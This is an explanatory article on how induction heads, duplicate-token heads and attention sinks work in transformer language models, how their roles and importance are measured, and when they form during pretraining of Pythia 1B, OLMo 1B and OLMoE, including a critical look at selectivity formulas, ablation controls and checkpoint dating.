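# What happens to induction heads and attention sinks during language model pretraining

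## What are induction heads, duplicate-token heads and attention sinks?

A language model predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from the tokens before it. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which stack two kinds of layers. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers (MLPs) process each position separately. Each attention layer contains several attention heads that run in parallel. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model whose internals researchers often study, has 12 attention layers with 12 heads each.

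The weights of these heads start out random. During pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text, many heads develop recognisable behaviours. An induction head copies from earlier text. If B followed A earlier, the head makes B a more likely prediction when A appears again. A duplicate-token head attends from a token to an earlier occurrence of the same token. An attention sink is a position, usually the first token, that receives a large share of attention whatever its content, and a head that attends mostly to that position is called a sink head.

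### The two parts of an attention head

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the usual way of describing a head. Each position has a running vector, called the residual stream. At the model's input, it holds little more than the token's identity. Every head reads from the residual stream and adds its result back, so heads in later layers can use what earlier heads wrote.

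The query-key part of a head sets where the head looks. From the vector $x_i$ at the current position the head computes a query $q_i$, and from the vector at every position $j$ up to and including the current one it computes a key $k_j$. The dot product of query and key measures how well they match, and the softmax function turns these scores into attention weights:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})}$$

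Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The weights are positive and sum to one for each position $i$.

The value-output part determines what the head writes. The head computes a value vector $v_j$ at each position, averages these vectors using the attention weights, and multiplies the average by an output matrix: $h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$. The head then adds $h_i$ to the residual stream at position $i$.

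Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head attends is separable from what it writes. Two heads can attend to the same token and write different things. A head can also put nearly all its attention on a token and write almost nothing, if that token's value vector is short. They therefore suggest multiplying attention weights by the length of the value vector before interpreting an attention plot.

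### Where each head looks

A language model receives a special start token followed by the sequence "A B C D E A", where the letters stand for arbitrary tokens. At the second A, it must predict the next token.

| Kind of head | Attends from the second A to | Typical contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | E, the token just before | The identity of the preceding token |
| Duplicate-token head | The first A | The fact that A has occurred before, and where |
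| Induction head | B, the token after the first A | A higher probability for B |
| Sink head | The start token | Often close to nothing |

The example needs the start token because without it the first A would be the first token. A sink head and a duplicate-token head would then both attend from the second A to the first, and we couldn't tell them apart. The targets of induction and duplicate-token heads are only one position apart.

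Researchers define induction heads differently. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) requires two properties on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and it must raise the score of the token it attends to (copying). *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) uses attention alone, sorting heads into six classes by comparing attention to a target position with attention elsewhere. Four of the classes are those in the table, and the other two are for heads that attend to the current token or to nearby tokens. Xu's companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), gives the same working definition of induction, which is attention from the second A to the position after the first. Under this definition, a head could lose the label because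 it attends elsewhere, since what it writes is not measured.

A head can also fit different rows of the table at different times. In *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, Li, Benna and colleagues (2024) fed GPT-2 small a random sequence twice and examined the head with the strongest induction pattern, head 1 of layer 5. During the first pass, when nothing had yet repeated, the head attended mostly to the start token, so it would look like a sink head on text without repetition. During the second pass, it attended to the token that had followed the current one in the first pass.

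### The standard route to induction

The vector at B initially encodes only "B", and the vector at the second A encodes only "A". As *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) puts it, the two positions share no information at the outset, so a single ordinary attention layer cannot find B from the second A, but two heads in different layers can.

The first step takes place at B, before the second A appears. A previous-token head attends from B to the A just before it, using position alone, and copies A's identity into the residual stream at B. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) adds that the head writes A's identity through a different mapping from the one that marks a token as being A, so a later head can distinguish the position holding A from the position after it.

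The second step happens at the second A. The induction head's query encodes "A", and its key at each position encodes the stored information about the preceding token. The query matches the key at B, so the head attends there, and its value-output part copies B into the prediction.

The previous-token head makes its contribution to this prediction when the model processes B. At the second A, it attends to E, but this doesn't affect the prediction. The induction head finds the match with the earlier A using the information the previous-token head stored at B, so no duplicate-token head is involved. Researchers call this arrangement K-composition because the output of one head affects the keys of another.

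Elhage and colleagues identified this circuit by analyzing the weights of a small model with two attention layers and no MLPs. They also tested it on random tokens repeated three times. The heads still attended to the right positions, even though knowing which words usually go together is no help on such text. After correcting a software bug, the team found that two of the model's induction heads used a more complicated circuit, which also drew on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

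Olsson and colleagues tested the idea from another side, by changing the architecture. They let each head blend the key at a position with the key one position earlier:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

where $\alpha$ is a number that each head learns and $\sigma(\alpha)$ lies between zero and one. This builds the previous-token step into the keys. One-layer models, which otherwise never make much use of distant context, now learned to do so, and models with two or more layers learned it earlier in training. That is good evidence that the shifted key is what the ordinary models were missing.

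### The second route

A model can reach the same result by matching first and shifting afterwards. If the start token is at position 0, the first A is at position 1 and B is at position 2. At the second A, an early duplicate-token head compares contents, finds the first A, and copies its position, 1, into the residual stream. A later head turns that into a query for position 2, attends to B and copies it. This is Q-composition, because the early head's output shapes the later head's query. Olsson and colleagues also call it a "pointer-arithmetic" mechanism.

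Like a standard induction head, the later head attends from the second A to B and makes the model more likely to predict B. Removing the duplicate-token head would break the second route, because the later head would no longer have a position to start from. The standard route would still work, since it depends on a previous-token head instead.

The second route works only if a head can copy a position from one place to another. GPT-2 allows this because it adds a position vector to each token's vector at the start, and Olsson and colleagues report seeing evidence of the mechanism there. Many other models use rotary encoding, which brings in position only when a head compares queries with keys. The residual stream then holds no ready-made position to copy, and Elhage and colleagues restrict the second route to models whose residual stream does hold position.

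The restriction may not be absolute. The online walkthrough *Induction heads—illustrated* points out that a transformer can work positions out again from other cues, though its author knew of no model that used such re-derived positions for induction. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) shows mathematically that, given a start token, one transformer block can recover absolute positions without any position encoding, and that three layers are then enough for induction. But this construction still relies on a previous-token head, as the standard mechanism does, and proving that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training would find them. There is little theory on rotary models in particular. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) says that the earlier work it surveys ignored the contribution of rotary encoding to induction heads.

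Duplicate-token heads have uses outside induction. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. In their account, duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first and write the first one's position, and other heads use that signal to steer the model away from "John" and towards "Mary". Unexpectedly, induction heads also flag "John" as a repeated name, so here they help to suppress a name, which is close to the opposite of copying a continuation.

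### Why attention collects on the first token

Softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, so an induction head must attend to something even when A has not occurred before and there is nothing to copy. If it spread its attention over the whole text, it would add an average of many unrelated value vectors to the residual stream. Concentrating on one token with a very short value vector adds almost nothing. In Elhage and colleagues' small models, induction heads that found no earlier match attended to the start token. The first token is convenient for this because it is the only one that every position can attend to.

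Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, put the argument in exact form. Let a head place at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention on a sink $s$, let its output be no longer than $\delta$, and let $V_{\max}$ be the length of the longest value vector in the text, with all lengths measured in the same space. Then

$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

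If a head puts 95% of its attention on the sink and outputs exactly zero, the sink's value vector can be at most about 5% as long as the longest one. They also trained a single head on a toy task with random vectors, in which it had to return zero for vectors on one side of a fixed boundary and return the rest unchanged. In the runs they tested, the head learned to give one token a near-zero value vector and to attend to that token whenever the correct output was zero. A permanently switched-off head could not have solved the task, because it could not have returned the other vectors unchanged.

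The same attention pattern can have another cause. If the sink's value vector is long, every position that attends to it receives the same large addition, so the sink broadcasts information. Fesser and colleagues found both kinds of sink in DINOv2-G, a large image model. Some had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length, while others had vectors of ordinary length. Their experiments cover toy models and image models, so the proportions in language models could well differ. The ambiguity still applies to language models because it follows from how attention works. Strong attention to the first token suggests that a head is idle, but confirming it requires checking what the head writes or what changes when the head is removed.

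### The abrupt arrival of induction heads

Interest in how these heads develop largely began with Olsson and colleagues, who followed 34 transformers through training. The largest had 13 billion parameters, although Xu describes the study as limited to models of at most 100 million. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this gap rose from less than 0.15 nats (a unit of prediction error) to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed level. For the large models, this rise came 1–2% of the way through training. Induction heads appeared during the rise, and the training loss curve showed a bump. The one-layer model had no induction heads and no such bump.

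Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning in models of any size. In small models, they tested this by removing heads one at a time and measuring the damage, a procedure called ablation. For small models without MLPs, they rate the causal evidence as strong, even for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning. For small models with MLPs, they rate the causal evidence as strong for some contribution but only medium for a majority. They did no ablations on the full-scale models, so the evidence for a majority there is correlational. It comes from as few as 15 checkpoints saved during training, and another mechanism that formed in the same window could have produced the correlation.

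One head in the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.85 for prefix matching on random tokens, which makes it an induction head by the formal test, but only 0.20 for copying. When real text contained the same sentence in English, French and German, the head attended across languages to the word that should come next in the translation. Examples like this make it plausible that induction heads do more than literal copying, but they cannot show how much of a model's in-context learning depends on induction heads.

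Olsson and colleagues also noted that a flat in-context learning score after the window does not mean that the underlying mechanism stays the same. Their case for induction heads is stronger at the transition than at the end of training. For a large model, more than 98% of training may still remain after the transition, and the weights keep changing throughout.

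## How are a head's role and its importance measured at a checkpoint?

Following a head through training requires measuring, at each checkpoint, where it attends and how much worse the model's predictions become without it. Xu measured both in three language models with public checkpoints. Pythia 1B, from the research group EleutherAI, is a dense model with 128 heads, trained on the Pile, a mixed collection of text. OLMo 1B, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a dense model with 256 heads. OLMoE 1B-7B, from the same institute, also has 256 heads but is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, so only about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters are used for any one token. According to Xu, OLMo 1B and OLMoE were both trained on DCLM, a filtered collection of web text.

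Xu reports 10 checkpoints per model and 30 runs in total, but the paper lists only 26 checkpoints (nine for Pythia, nine for OLMo and eight for OLMoE). The list may be incomplete, since a few results come from checkpoints not on it, such as OLMoE after 2,516 billion training tokens. The discrepancy doesn't affect any single measurement, but it leaves some doubt about how precisely the study can date a change.

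### The test text and the six classes

The test consists of 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens, each with the form "filler A B filler A". A and B are random tokens from a pool of 9,900. Every checkpoint receives the same sequences.

At the second A, Xu records how much attention each head pays to six targets. Four are the tokens that induction, duplicate-token, previous-token and sink heads attend to. The other two are the current token (self) and the tokens two to five places back (local), over which attention is averaged.

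Xu measures a head's selectivity for each class of target by dividing its attention to that target by a baseline for other positions. A head gets the label of its highest-scoring class if that score is at least 30×. A head belongs to the induction circuit if its induction selectivity is at least 50×, whatever its label. The threshold for the previous-token circuit is 100× because previous-token scores tend to be much higher.

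A head can therefore be labelled a sink and still belong to the induction circuit. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, head 14 of layer 11 in Pythia 410M is labelled a sink because it scores 287× for the first token and 124× for induction, but removing that head alone halved the model's accuracy on the induction test. A head whose label changes during training hasn't necessarily left the induction circuit.

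The labels also depend on where in the text Xu takes the measurement. In a 124-million-parameter model, Xu compared the labels at five positions. Eleven of 14 self heads and seven of nine previous-token heads kept the same label at all five. About a fifth of the labels changed. There is no comparable check for the three larger models.

The blog post *some common confusion about induction heads* distinguishes two definitions of an induction head that researchers often confuse. One describes a mechanism, which researchers have established only in toy models. The other describes behaviour, and the post calls it useful but incomplete. Xu's screen is behavioural, so it shows that a head that passes attends to B on this kind of text, but it doesn't identify which circuit directs the attention there.

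### What a selectivity of 50× means

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* prints a formula for selectivity. If $a$ is the share of attention on the target, $T$ the number of tokens and $k$ the number of target positions, then

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{a}{1/(T-k)} = a\,(T-k)$$

With 256 tokens and one target, selectivity calculated this way can't exceed 255, because $a$ can't exceed 1. But Xu reports a first-token selectivity of 585× for one OLMoE head, and the top previous-token head in Pythia 1B reaches 98 million, so these numbers must have been calculated differently.

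The text describes the baseline as "uniform-other", which suggests the average attention on each of the other positions. That average is $(1-a)/(T-k)$, and dividing by it gives

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{a\,(T-k)}{1-a}$$

This ratio has no upper limit, since the denominator shrinks towards zero as the head concentrates on its target. Franco and Crovella used this kind of comparison in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, where they defined "relative attention" as a head's preference for one token over the average of the other tokens.

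Another experiment in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* can be used to test the two formulas, because it reports both attention share and selectivity for four heads. The 51-million-parameter model had to recall a codeword from earlier in a text. The heads' attention shares on the codeword were 0.146, 0.139, 0.228 and 0.268, and their selectivities were 42×, 43×, 76× and 95×. Under the printed formula, selectivity divided by attention should equal $T-k$ for every head, but it comes to 288, 309, 333 and 354, with the highest values for the two heads with the most attention. Solving the second formula for $T-k$ gives 246, 266, 257 and 259, roughly what a single text length and some rounding would produce.

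The second formula is still inferred from published numbers, and checking it against Xu's released code would show whether it is correct. The table converts several selectivities into shares of attention, assuming 256 tokens and one target.

| Selectivity | Share under the printed formula | Share under the inferred formula |
|---|---|---|
| 30× | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 50× | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 165× | 0.65 | 0.39 |
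| 585× | Impossible | 0.70 |
| 27,776× | Impossible | 0.99 |

By the inferred formula, a head counts as part of the induction circuit when about a sixth of its attention falls on B. Large differences in selectivity can correspond to modest differences in attention, especially near the top of the scale. An increase from 585× to 27,776× multiplies the selectivity score by 47 but raises the share of attention on B only from 0.70 to 0.99.

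The 50× threshold is also strict. Xu estimated a noise floor by measuring selectivity for randomly chosen positions instead of B. At five checkpoints of Pythia 1B, the 99th percentile of these scores was between 1.45× and 2.08×. At the end of training, 33 of Pythia's 128 heads scored above that floor for induction, but only three passed 50×. A head that scores 10× fails the screen even though it places about 4% of its attention on B, roughly ten times an even share.

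### What happens to the score when a sink grows

The inferred formula can't fully explain the scores either. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, a companion paper on more complex tasks, reports that head 1 of layer 4 in Pythia 1B scores 1,433× for the first token, 73× for the previous token, 70× for the current token and 39× for local tokens. The formula converts the first three scores to 85%, 22% and 22% of the head's attention, which add up to 129%.

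The most likely explanation is that the baseline leaves out all the named targets and averages only over the remaining positions. The scores would then correspond to about 72% of attention on the first token, 4% each on the previous and current tokens, and 8% on the four local tokens together, which leaves some attention for the other positions. Xu may instead have calculated a ratio for each sequence and then averaged the ratios, in which case a few extreme sequences could inflate the scores.

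How to read a falling induction score depends on the baseline. Suppose a head puts 40% of its attention on B and spreads the other 60% evenly, which gives an induction selectivity of about 170×. If the first token then starts to receive half of the head's attention, softmax halves every other weight, so B keeps 20% and the ordinary tokens share 30%.

If the baseline includes the first token, selectivity drops from 170× to 64×, and then to 22× once the sink takes 80% of the attention and leaves B with 8%. The head then fails the screen, even though its attention to B relative to any ordinary token is as strong as before. If the baseline leaves out the first token, selectivity stays near 170× throughout, because attention to B and to the ordinary tokens falls by about the same proportion. With this baseline, a fall in selectivity would mean that the head had become worse at distinguishing B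 from ordinary tokens.

The Pythia scores suggest that the baseline excludes the first token. If so, a growing sink doesn't by itself push a head out of the induction circuit, and the shares in the table are upper limits. For example, if half of a head's attention goes to the first token, an induction selectivity of 50× corresponds to about 8% of its attention on B, compared with 16% for a head without a sink.

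However, a stable score can hide a change in what the head writes. In the example, the weight on B's value vector fell from 0.4 to 0.2, so the head copies half as much of B into the residual stream. The plain share of attention would show this drop. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) uses such a share as its induction score, averaged over a list of 1,000 tokens that appears twice. Reporting both the score and the plain share for every head would show whether a head has lost its preference for B or just shifted weight to the first token.

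### The spectral signal

Selectivity can only detect patterns that someone thought to look for. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* adds a measure that needs no target positions and is based on how much a head's output varies across sequences.

Xu takes the head's output at the second A in all 2,000 sequences, before the output matrix $W_O$ acts on it, and stacks these vectors as the rows of a matrix. A singular value decomposition splits the matrix into independent directions, with $\sigma_i$ as the strength of direction $i$. The participation ratio (PR) is then

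$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}, \qquad \mathrm{PR} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

If all outputs lie along one direction, PR is 1. If they spread equally over $n$ directions, PR is $n$. To rank heads over a whole training run, Xu adds up the signal across checkpoints:

$$I = \sum_t \max(\mathrm{PR}_t - 1,\ 0)\,\Delta\log(\text{tokens}_t)$$

The sum measures time on a logarithmic scale, so the period from 3 to 30 billion tokens counts as much as that from 30 to 300 billion.

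PR can rise well before a recognisable pattern appears. In Pythia 1B, head 4 of layer 4 ends training with the highest induction score. Xu found that its PR jumped from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens. Its induction selectivity was only 0.2× at 0.54 billion tokens and still below 4× at about 1.1 billion, but reached 172× by the next checkpoint, at 6.3 billion. For all ten heads in the three final induction circuits, PR rose at or before the checkpoint where the head's selectivity passed 50×.

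That makes a high PR an early sign that a head is doing something varied, but it doesn't show what the head is doing. The PR of 27 at 0.54 billion tokens, for example, did not indicate induction. An untrained head can also have a high PR. In the Pythia models, first-layer heads start at a PR of about 60 because they average over the whole text at random, and many end training far lower.

PR also doesn't depend on the size of a head's output. Multiplying every output by 0.001 leaves all the $p_i$ unchanged, so a head that writes almost nothing can have the same PR as one that writes a great deal. This is a problem for sink heads. If the first token's value vector is close to zero, most of what the head writes may come from the small amount of attention it gives to other tokens, and that output varies with the text. Xu reports that sink heads sustain high PR but doesn't test this explanation.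 PR can also be misleadingly low, because a head that writes a large constant vector plus a small informative one will have a PR near 1.

The spectral ranking misses most induction heads in larger models. In Pythia 410M, 11 heads pass the induction screen, but only three of them are in the ranking's top 30. Xu therefore screens every head for induction and uses ablation to test which ones the model depends on.

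### Removing heads from the model

Xu ablates a group of heads by setting their outputs to zero, then counts how often the model's top prediction after the second A is still B. As a matched-random control, Xu removes the same number of other heads from each layer, to check whether removing any few heads from those layers would do similar damage. Xu also removes all the heads in those layers at once, to find the largest effect the layers could have.

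The 50× threshold came from this procedure. In Pythia 410M, removing the 11 heads above 50× took accuracy from 3.7% to zero. Xu then applied the same threshold to the three larger models at the end of training:

| Model | Accuracy before ablation | Heads at 50× or more | Accuracy without them | Accuracy after one random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 3 | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 3 | 0.05% | 2.20% |
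| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 4 | 0.00% | 1.30% |

The circuit's size depends on the threshold, most of all in Pythia 1B. Removing that model's six heads above 30× lowers accuracy further, to 0.05%, and removing the 11 heads above 10× lowers it to zero. In OLMo, removing just the two heads above 100× lowers accuracy to 0.05%. A fixed cutoff of 50× can therefore exclude heads that matter in one model and include a head with no measurable additional effect in another.

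Accuracy before ablation is very low. Out of 2,000 sequences, Pythia gets 81 right, OLMoE 96 and OLMo 20. Guessing among the 9,900 possible tokens would get less than one right, so the models clearly use the earlier pair, but they rarely rank B first. Larger models also do poorly on this kind of text. Bajaj and colleagues gave models with 7 to 9 billion parameters a list of 500 random words followed by a repeat of one of them. In the instruction-tuned versions with a single induction head removed, the probability of the correct next word ranged from 0.07% to 4.3%. One earlier occurrence in random text may be weak evidence that a pair will repeat.

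An ablation can't lower accuracy by more than the model had before it, which limits the drop to 4.05 percentage points in the final Pythia model. At the checkpoint where induction first appears, Xu reports drops of about 10 points in both Pythia and OLMoE, so accuracy there must have been at least about 10%. A 4-point drop could therefore remove nearly all of the model's accuracy at the end of training, but less than half of it at the earlier checkpoint. Xu's comparison lists the drops without the accuracies before ablation, which makes it hard to tell whether a group of heads has become less important or the model has become worse at the whole test.

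### How noisy the random controls are

One random control in Pythia 1B gave a startling result. Xu removed 11 random heads to match the 11 heads above 10×, and accuracy rose from 4.05% to 36.05%. That is 721 correct answers instead of 81. Xu repeated the control with eight other random selections in each model:

| Model | Accuracy before ablation | First control | Mean of eight more | Standard deviation | Range |
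|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 8.20 points | 0.65–28.30% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.40 points | 0.75–1.95% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.49 points | 3.85–15.60% |

The first Pythia control draw was extreme, but another reached 28.30%, so large rises do happen. Xu tried removing only sink heads from the same layers, then removing a few suspect heads on their own. Neither test reproduced the rise, and Xu found no consistent mechanism.

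Other experiments suggest that such rises are real effects. Bajaj and colleagues found that, in seven of the eight models they tested, removing 100 random heads made the correct next word more likely, while removing the 100 strongest induction heads generally made it less likely where the intact model had favoured it. They suggest that some other heads normally work against induction. Xu saw something similar in Pythia 1B on a different task, where the model reads which cities two people live in and then has to recall one person's city. Removing five heads, four of them mainly sink heads, raised accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%. Removing random heads is therefore a poor baseline for "no effect", since those heads may have been suppressing induction.

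For the developmental study, Xu compared each final ablation with four to eight random controls and reported a z-score, the difference between the ablation's effect and the average control effect, divided by the standard deviation of the controls:

$$z = \frac{\Delta_{\text{heads}} - \bar{\Delta}_{\text{random}}}{s_{\text{random}}}$$

A strongly negative z-score means that the heads matter more than random heads from the same layers. But when the controls vary as much as they do in Pythia, even a complete loss of accuracy may not produce one. Removing the 11 heads above 10× reduces accuracy to zero, yet the z-score against the eight further controls is only about −1. Ranking the outcomes is more informative here. Zero is below all nine random controls, the lowest of which was 0.65%. OLMo and OLMoE show the same ordering, so the Pythia z-score understates the evidence that the screened heads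 matter.

Using so few controls is another weakness. With only four draws, the true standard deviation could plausibly be almost four times the estimate, which would turn a z of −4 into about −1. A single control is even less reliable. In OLMoE, the control for the four-head circuit cut accuracy from 4.80% to 1.30%, nearly three-quarters of the effect of removing the circuit itself. Xu attributes this to other induction-related heads in the same layers. But the nine OLMoE controls for the 10× screen removed at least as many heads, and none of them left accuracy below 3.85%, so the 1.30% may well have been an unlucky draw.

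### What ablation can miss

Zero ablation sets a head's output to zero, which removes everything the head writes, including any part that is the same on every text. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over the test batch, which keeps the constant part and removes only what varies with the text. The two methods should agree for a head that writes almost nothing. But if a sink head adds the same vector to the residual stream on every text, later layers may have come to depend on that vector, so zero ablation could do considerable damage while mean ablation does almost none.

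Comparing the two would therefore help separate idle sink heads from broadcasting ones. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* and the developmental study describe zeroing heads, while Xu's paper on more complex tasks describes mean ablation, so the drops in the three papers may not be directly comparable.

Redundancy can make an important head look useless. In the 51-million-parameter model with the codeword task, four heads in the first layer look up the codeword. Xu removed them one at a time and then together:

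| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84.3% |
| Head 3 | 83.1% |
| Head 6 | 80.7% |
| Head 14 | 77.2% |
| Head 15 | 59.6% |
| All four | 15.1% |

A small effect from removing a single head is weak evidence that the head does nothing, because the remaining heads can supply most of what it would have written. Removing head 3 alone causes a loss of about 1 point. The losses from removing each of the four heads individually add up to 37 points, but removing all four together causes a loss of 69. Removing a head along with its likely substitutes is therefore a better test.

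Counting only the top prediction can also hide an effect. In OLMoE, Xu removed heads that attend to the repeated name in sentences like "Mary and John went to the store". Accuracy barely changed because the correct name still came first, but its lead over the wrong name in the model's scores fell from 3.95 units to 0.95. The reverse problem is likely to be common on the induction test. B rarely comes first even in the intact model, so on most of the 2,000 sequences the count would miss any drop in B's ranking. Averaging the model's score for B would use every sequence.

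### Do the same heads matter on ordinary text?

All of these measurements use artificial sequences, so a head could matter on the test but do little on normal prose. Xu checked this for OLMoE with passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Xu used only positions where the correct next token had appeared earlier in the passage, since induction could help there.

Removing the four-head circuit lowered accuracy at these positions 7.5 times as much as removing random heads from the same layers, and its effect on the model's score for the correct token was 13.5 times as large. In Pythia 410M, removing the induction heads also worsened predictions at such positions. These results are good evidence that the artificial test identifies heads that OLMoE uses on real text.

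The natural-text result is weaker evidence that these four heads carry out most of the induction in natural text. The ratio of 7.5 is relative to the effect of random heads, so the loss itself could be large or small. Many of the chosen positions probably don't require induction, because common words such as "the" recur in almost any passage and a model can often predict them from grammar. Xu also didn't repeat the check at earlier checkpoints, so the results can't rule out that a head that weakens on the artificial test during training might still copy from earlier text in ordinary prose.

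## When do induction heads and attention sinks form?

In all three of Xu's models, induction heads form within roughly the first 2% of training, and sink heads become the majority much later. At least three heads pass the 50× induction screen by about 6 billion training tokens in Pythia 1B, 23 billion in OLMo 1B and 20 billion in OLMoE. Half of all heads in these models are sink heads by 300 billion, 264 billion and 419 billion tokens, respectively.

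Each date is the first sampled checkpoint that meets the condition. The change happened between the previous checkpoint and this one, so the table gives intervals, in billions of tokens, based on the checkpoints Xu lists.

| Event | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads pass the induction screen | 1.1–6.3 | 10–23 | By 20 |
| 10% of heads are sink heads | 1.1–6.3 | 117–264 | 20–41 |
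| 30% of heads are sink heads | 21–80 | 117–264 | 41–104 |
| 50% of heads are sink heads | 80–300 | 117–264 | 104–419 |
| 70% of heads are sink heads | Never | 117–264 | 838–1,677 |
| End of training | 300 | 3,048 | 5,117 |
| Share of sink heads at the end | 57.8% | 80.9% | 75.8% |

A difference of a few heads could change some of these dates. Pythia had 38 sink heads out of 128 at 21 billion tokens, one short of 30%. At the next checkpoint, at 80 billion tokens, it had 59, five short of half, so it may have reached half well before 300 billion. OLMoE was one head short of 70% at 838 billion tokens.

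Small differences in timing between models also mean little. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) shows that induction heads form after fewer tokens when the batch or the context is smaller. Each OLMoE training step used about 4 million tokens, twice as many as a step in the other two models, and this difference alone could change when its induction heads formed.

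### Which comes first?

Xu concludes that induction precedes attention sinks by a factor of 10 to 20 in OLMo and OLMoE. But this compares the arrival of three induction heads with the arrival of 128 sink heads. With a 10% milestone for sinks instead, the gap in OLMoE shrinks from a factor of 21 to two. OLMoE's earliest public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, already has at least five induction heads and nine sink heads, so nobody can tell from the public checkpoints which kind appeared first.

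The order is clearer in OLMo, where three heads pass the induction screen by 23 billion tokens and there are still no sink heads at 52 billion. Xu's sink counts suggest that the first sinks formed between 52 and 117 billion tokens. However, one passage in the paper puts the first sink head, in layer 4, at 10 billion tokens. This conflicts with the counts unless that head later stopped being a sink, which Xu reports never happens.

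In Pythia, neither kind of head exists at 1.1 billion tokens and both exist at 6.3 billion, so we can't tell from the main set of checkpoints which formed first. Xu's separate noise measurements narrow down when induction heads formed, because they include a checkpoint at step 1,000, or about 2.1 billion tokens, where the strongest head already scores 125× for induction. Xu gives no sink count for that checkpoint, so the first sinks could have formed before or after it. Counting sinks there would take little work and could help determine which came first.

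*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li, 2026) supports the earlier date for induction with a more detailed history of two smaller models, Pythia 160M and 410M, at 22 checkpoints each. Almost nothing changed during the first 0.5 billion tokens. The previous-token score then reached 0.37 at step 512 and 0.95 at step 1,000 in both models. Induction followed within the same window of 1 to 4 billion tokens, along with the connection that lets an induction head use the previous-token head's output. The models also became better at predicting the second copy of a repeated random sequence.

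This order is what the standard route to induction would predict. In OLMo, previous-token heads reach Xu's milestone at 117 billion tokens, long after induction. That may not contradict this order, because the milestone requires 30 previous-token heads and one may be enough to supply an induction head.

Xu's table gives an even earlier date, 0.5 billion tokens, for the appearance of one of Pythia 1B's three final induction heads. That date is doubtful, because Li's models showed no induction behaviour at that point and Xu writes elsewhere in the paper that no head passed the screen before about 6 billion tokens. The early score could be a fluke, since even randomly chosen target positions occasionally score above 50×.

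Li did not measure attention sinks, so we can't use these results to determine whether induction heads or attention sinks form first in Pythia. The results do show that heads keep changing long after induction appears. Between 4 and 300 billion tokens, the query-key weights of most heads moved well away from the pattern that random weights produce. Sink heads accumulate in Pythia 1B during the same period, but this overlap at most suggests that the two changes are related.

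### How sharp is the jump in OLMo?

The share of sink heads in Pythia rises from 10.9% at 6.3 billion tokens to 46.1% at 80 billion and 57.8% at the end of training. In OLMoE it rises from 3.5% at 20 billion tokens to 42.2% at 104 billion, 50.8% at 419 billion, 69.9% at 838 billion and 75.8% at the end. OLMo has no sink heads through 52 billion tokens. Their share is 7.4% at 117 billion and 70.3% at the next checkpoint, at 264 billion. Xu describes the rise as gradual in Pythia and OLMoE and as a sharp phase transition in OLMo.

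The two OLMo checkpoints are 147 billion tokens, or 70,000 training steps, apart. The heads might all have switched within a thousand steps, or one after another over the whole interval, so the checkpoints only give an average speed. How that speed compares with the other models' depends on the scale. The table shows periods when each model's share rose quickly, including two for OLMoE.

| Model | Tokens | Rise in sink share | Rise per doubling of tokens | Rise per billion tokens |
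|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 6.3–21 billion | 19 points | 11 points | 1.3 points |
| OLMo 1B | 117–264 billion | 63 points | 54 points | 0.43 points |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 20–104 billion | 39 points | 16 points | 0.46 points |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 419–838 billion | 19 points | 19 points | 0.05 points |

On Xu's logarithmic scale, the share of sink heads rises about three times as fast in OLMo as in either of OLMoE's two periods of growth. Per billion tokens, OLMo's rise is about as fast as OLMoE's first, and Pythia's is faster than both. OLMo's curve looks steep largely because its rise comes late, when each doubling of training covers many more tokens. The evidence that OLMo's rise starts late is stronger than the evidence that it is sharp. At around 110 billion tokens, 7% of OLMo's heads are sink heads, compared with 42% of OLMoE's.

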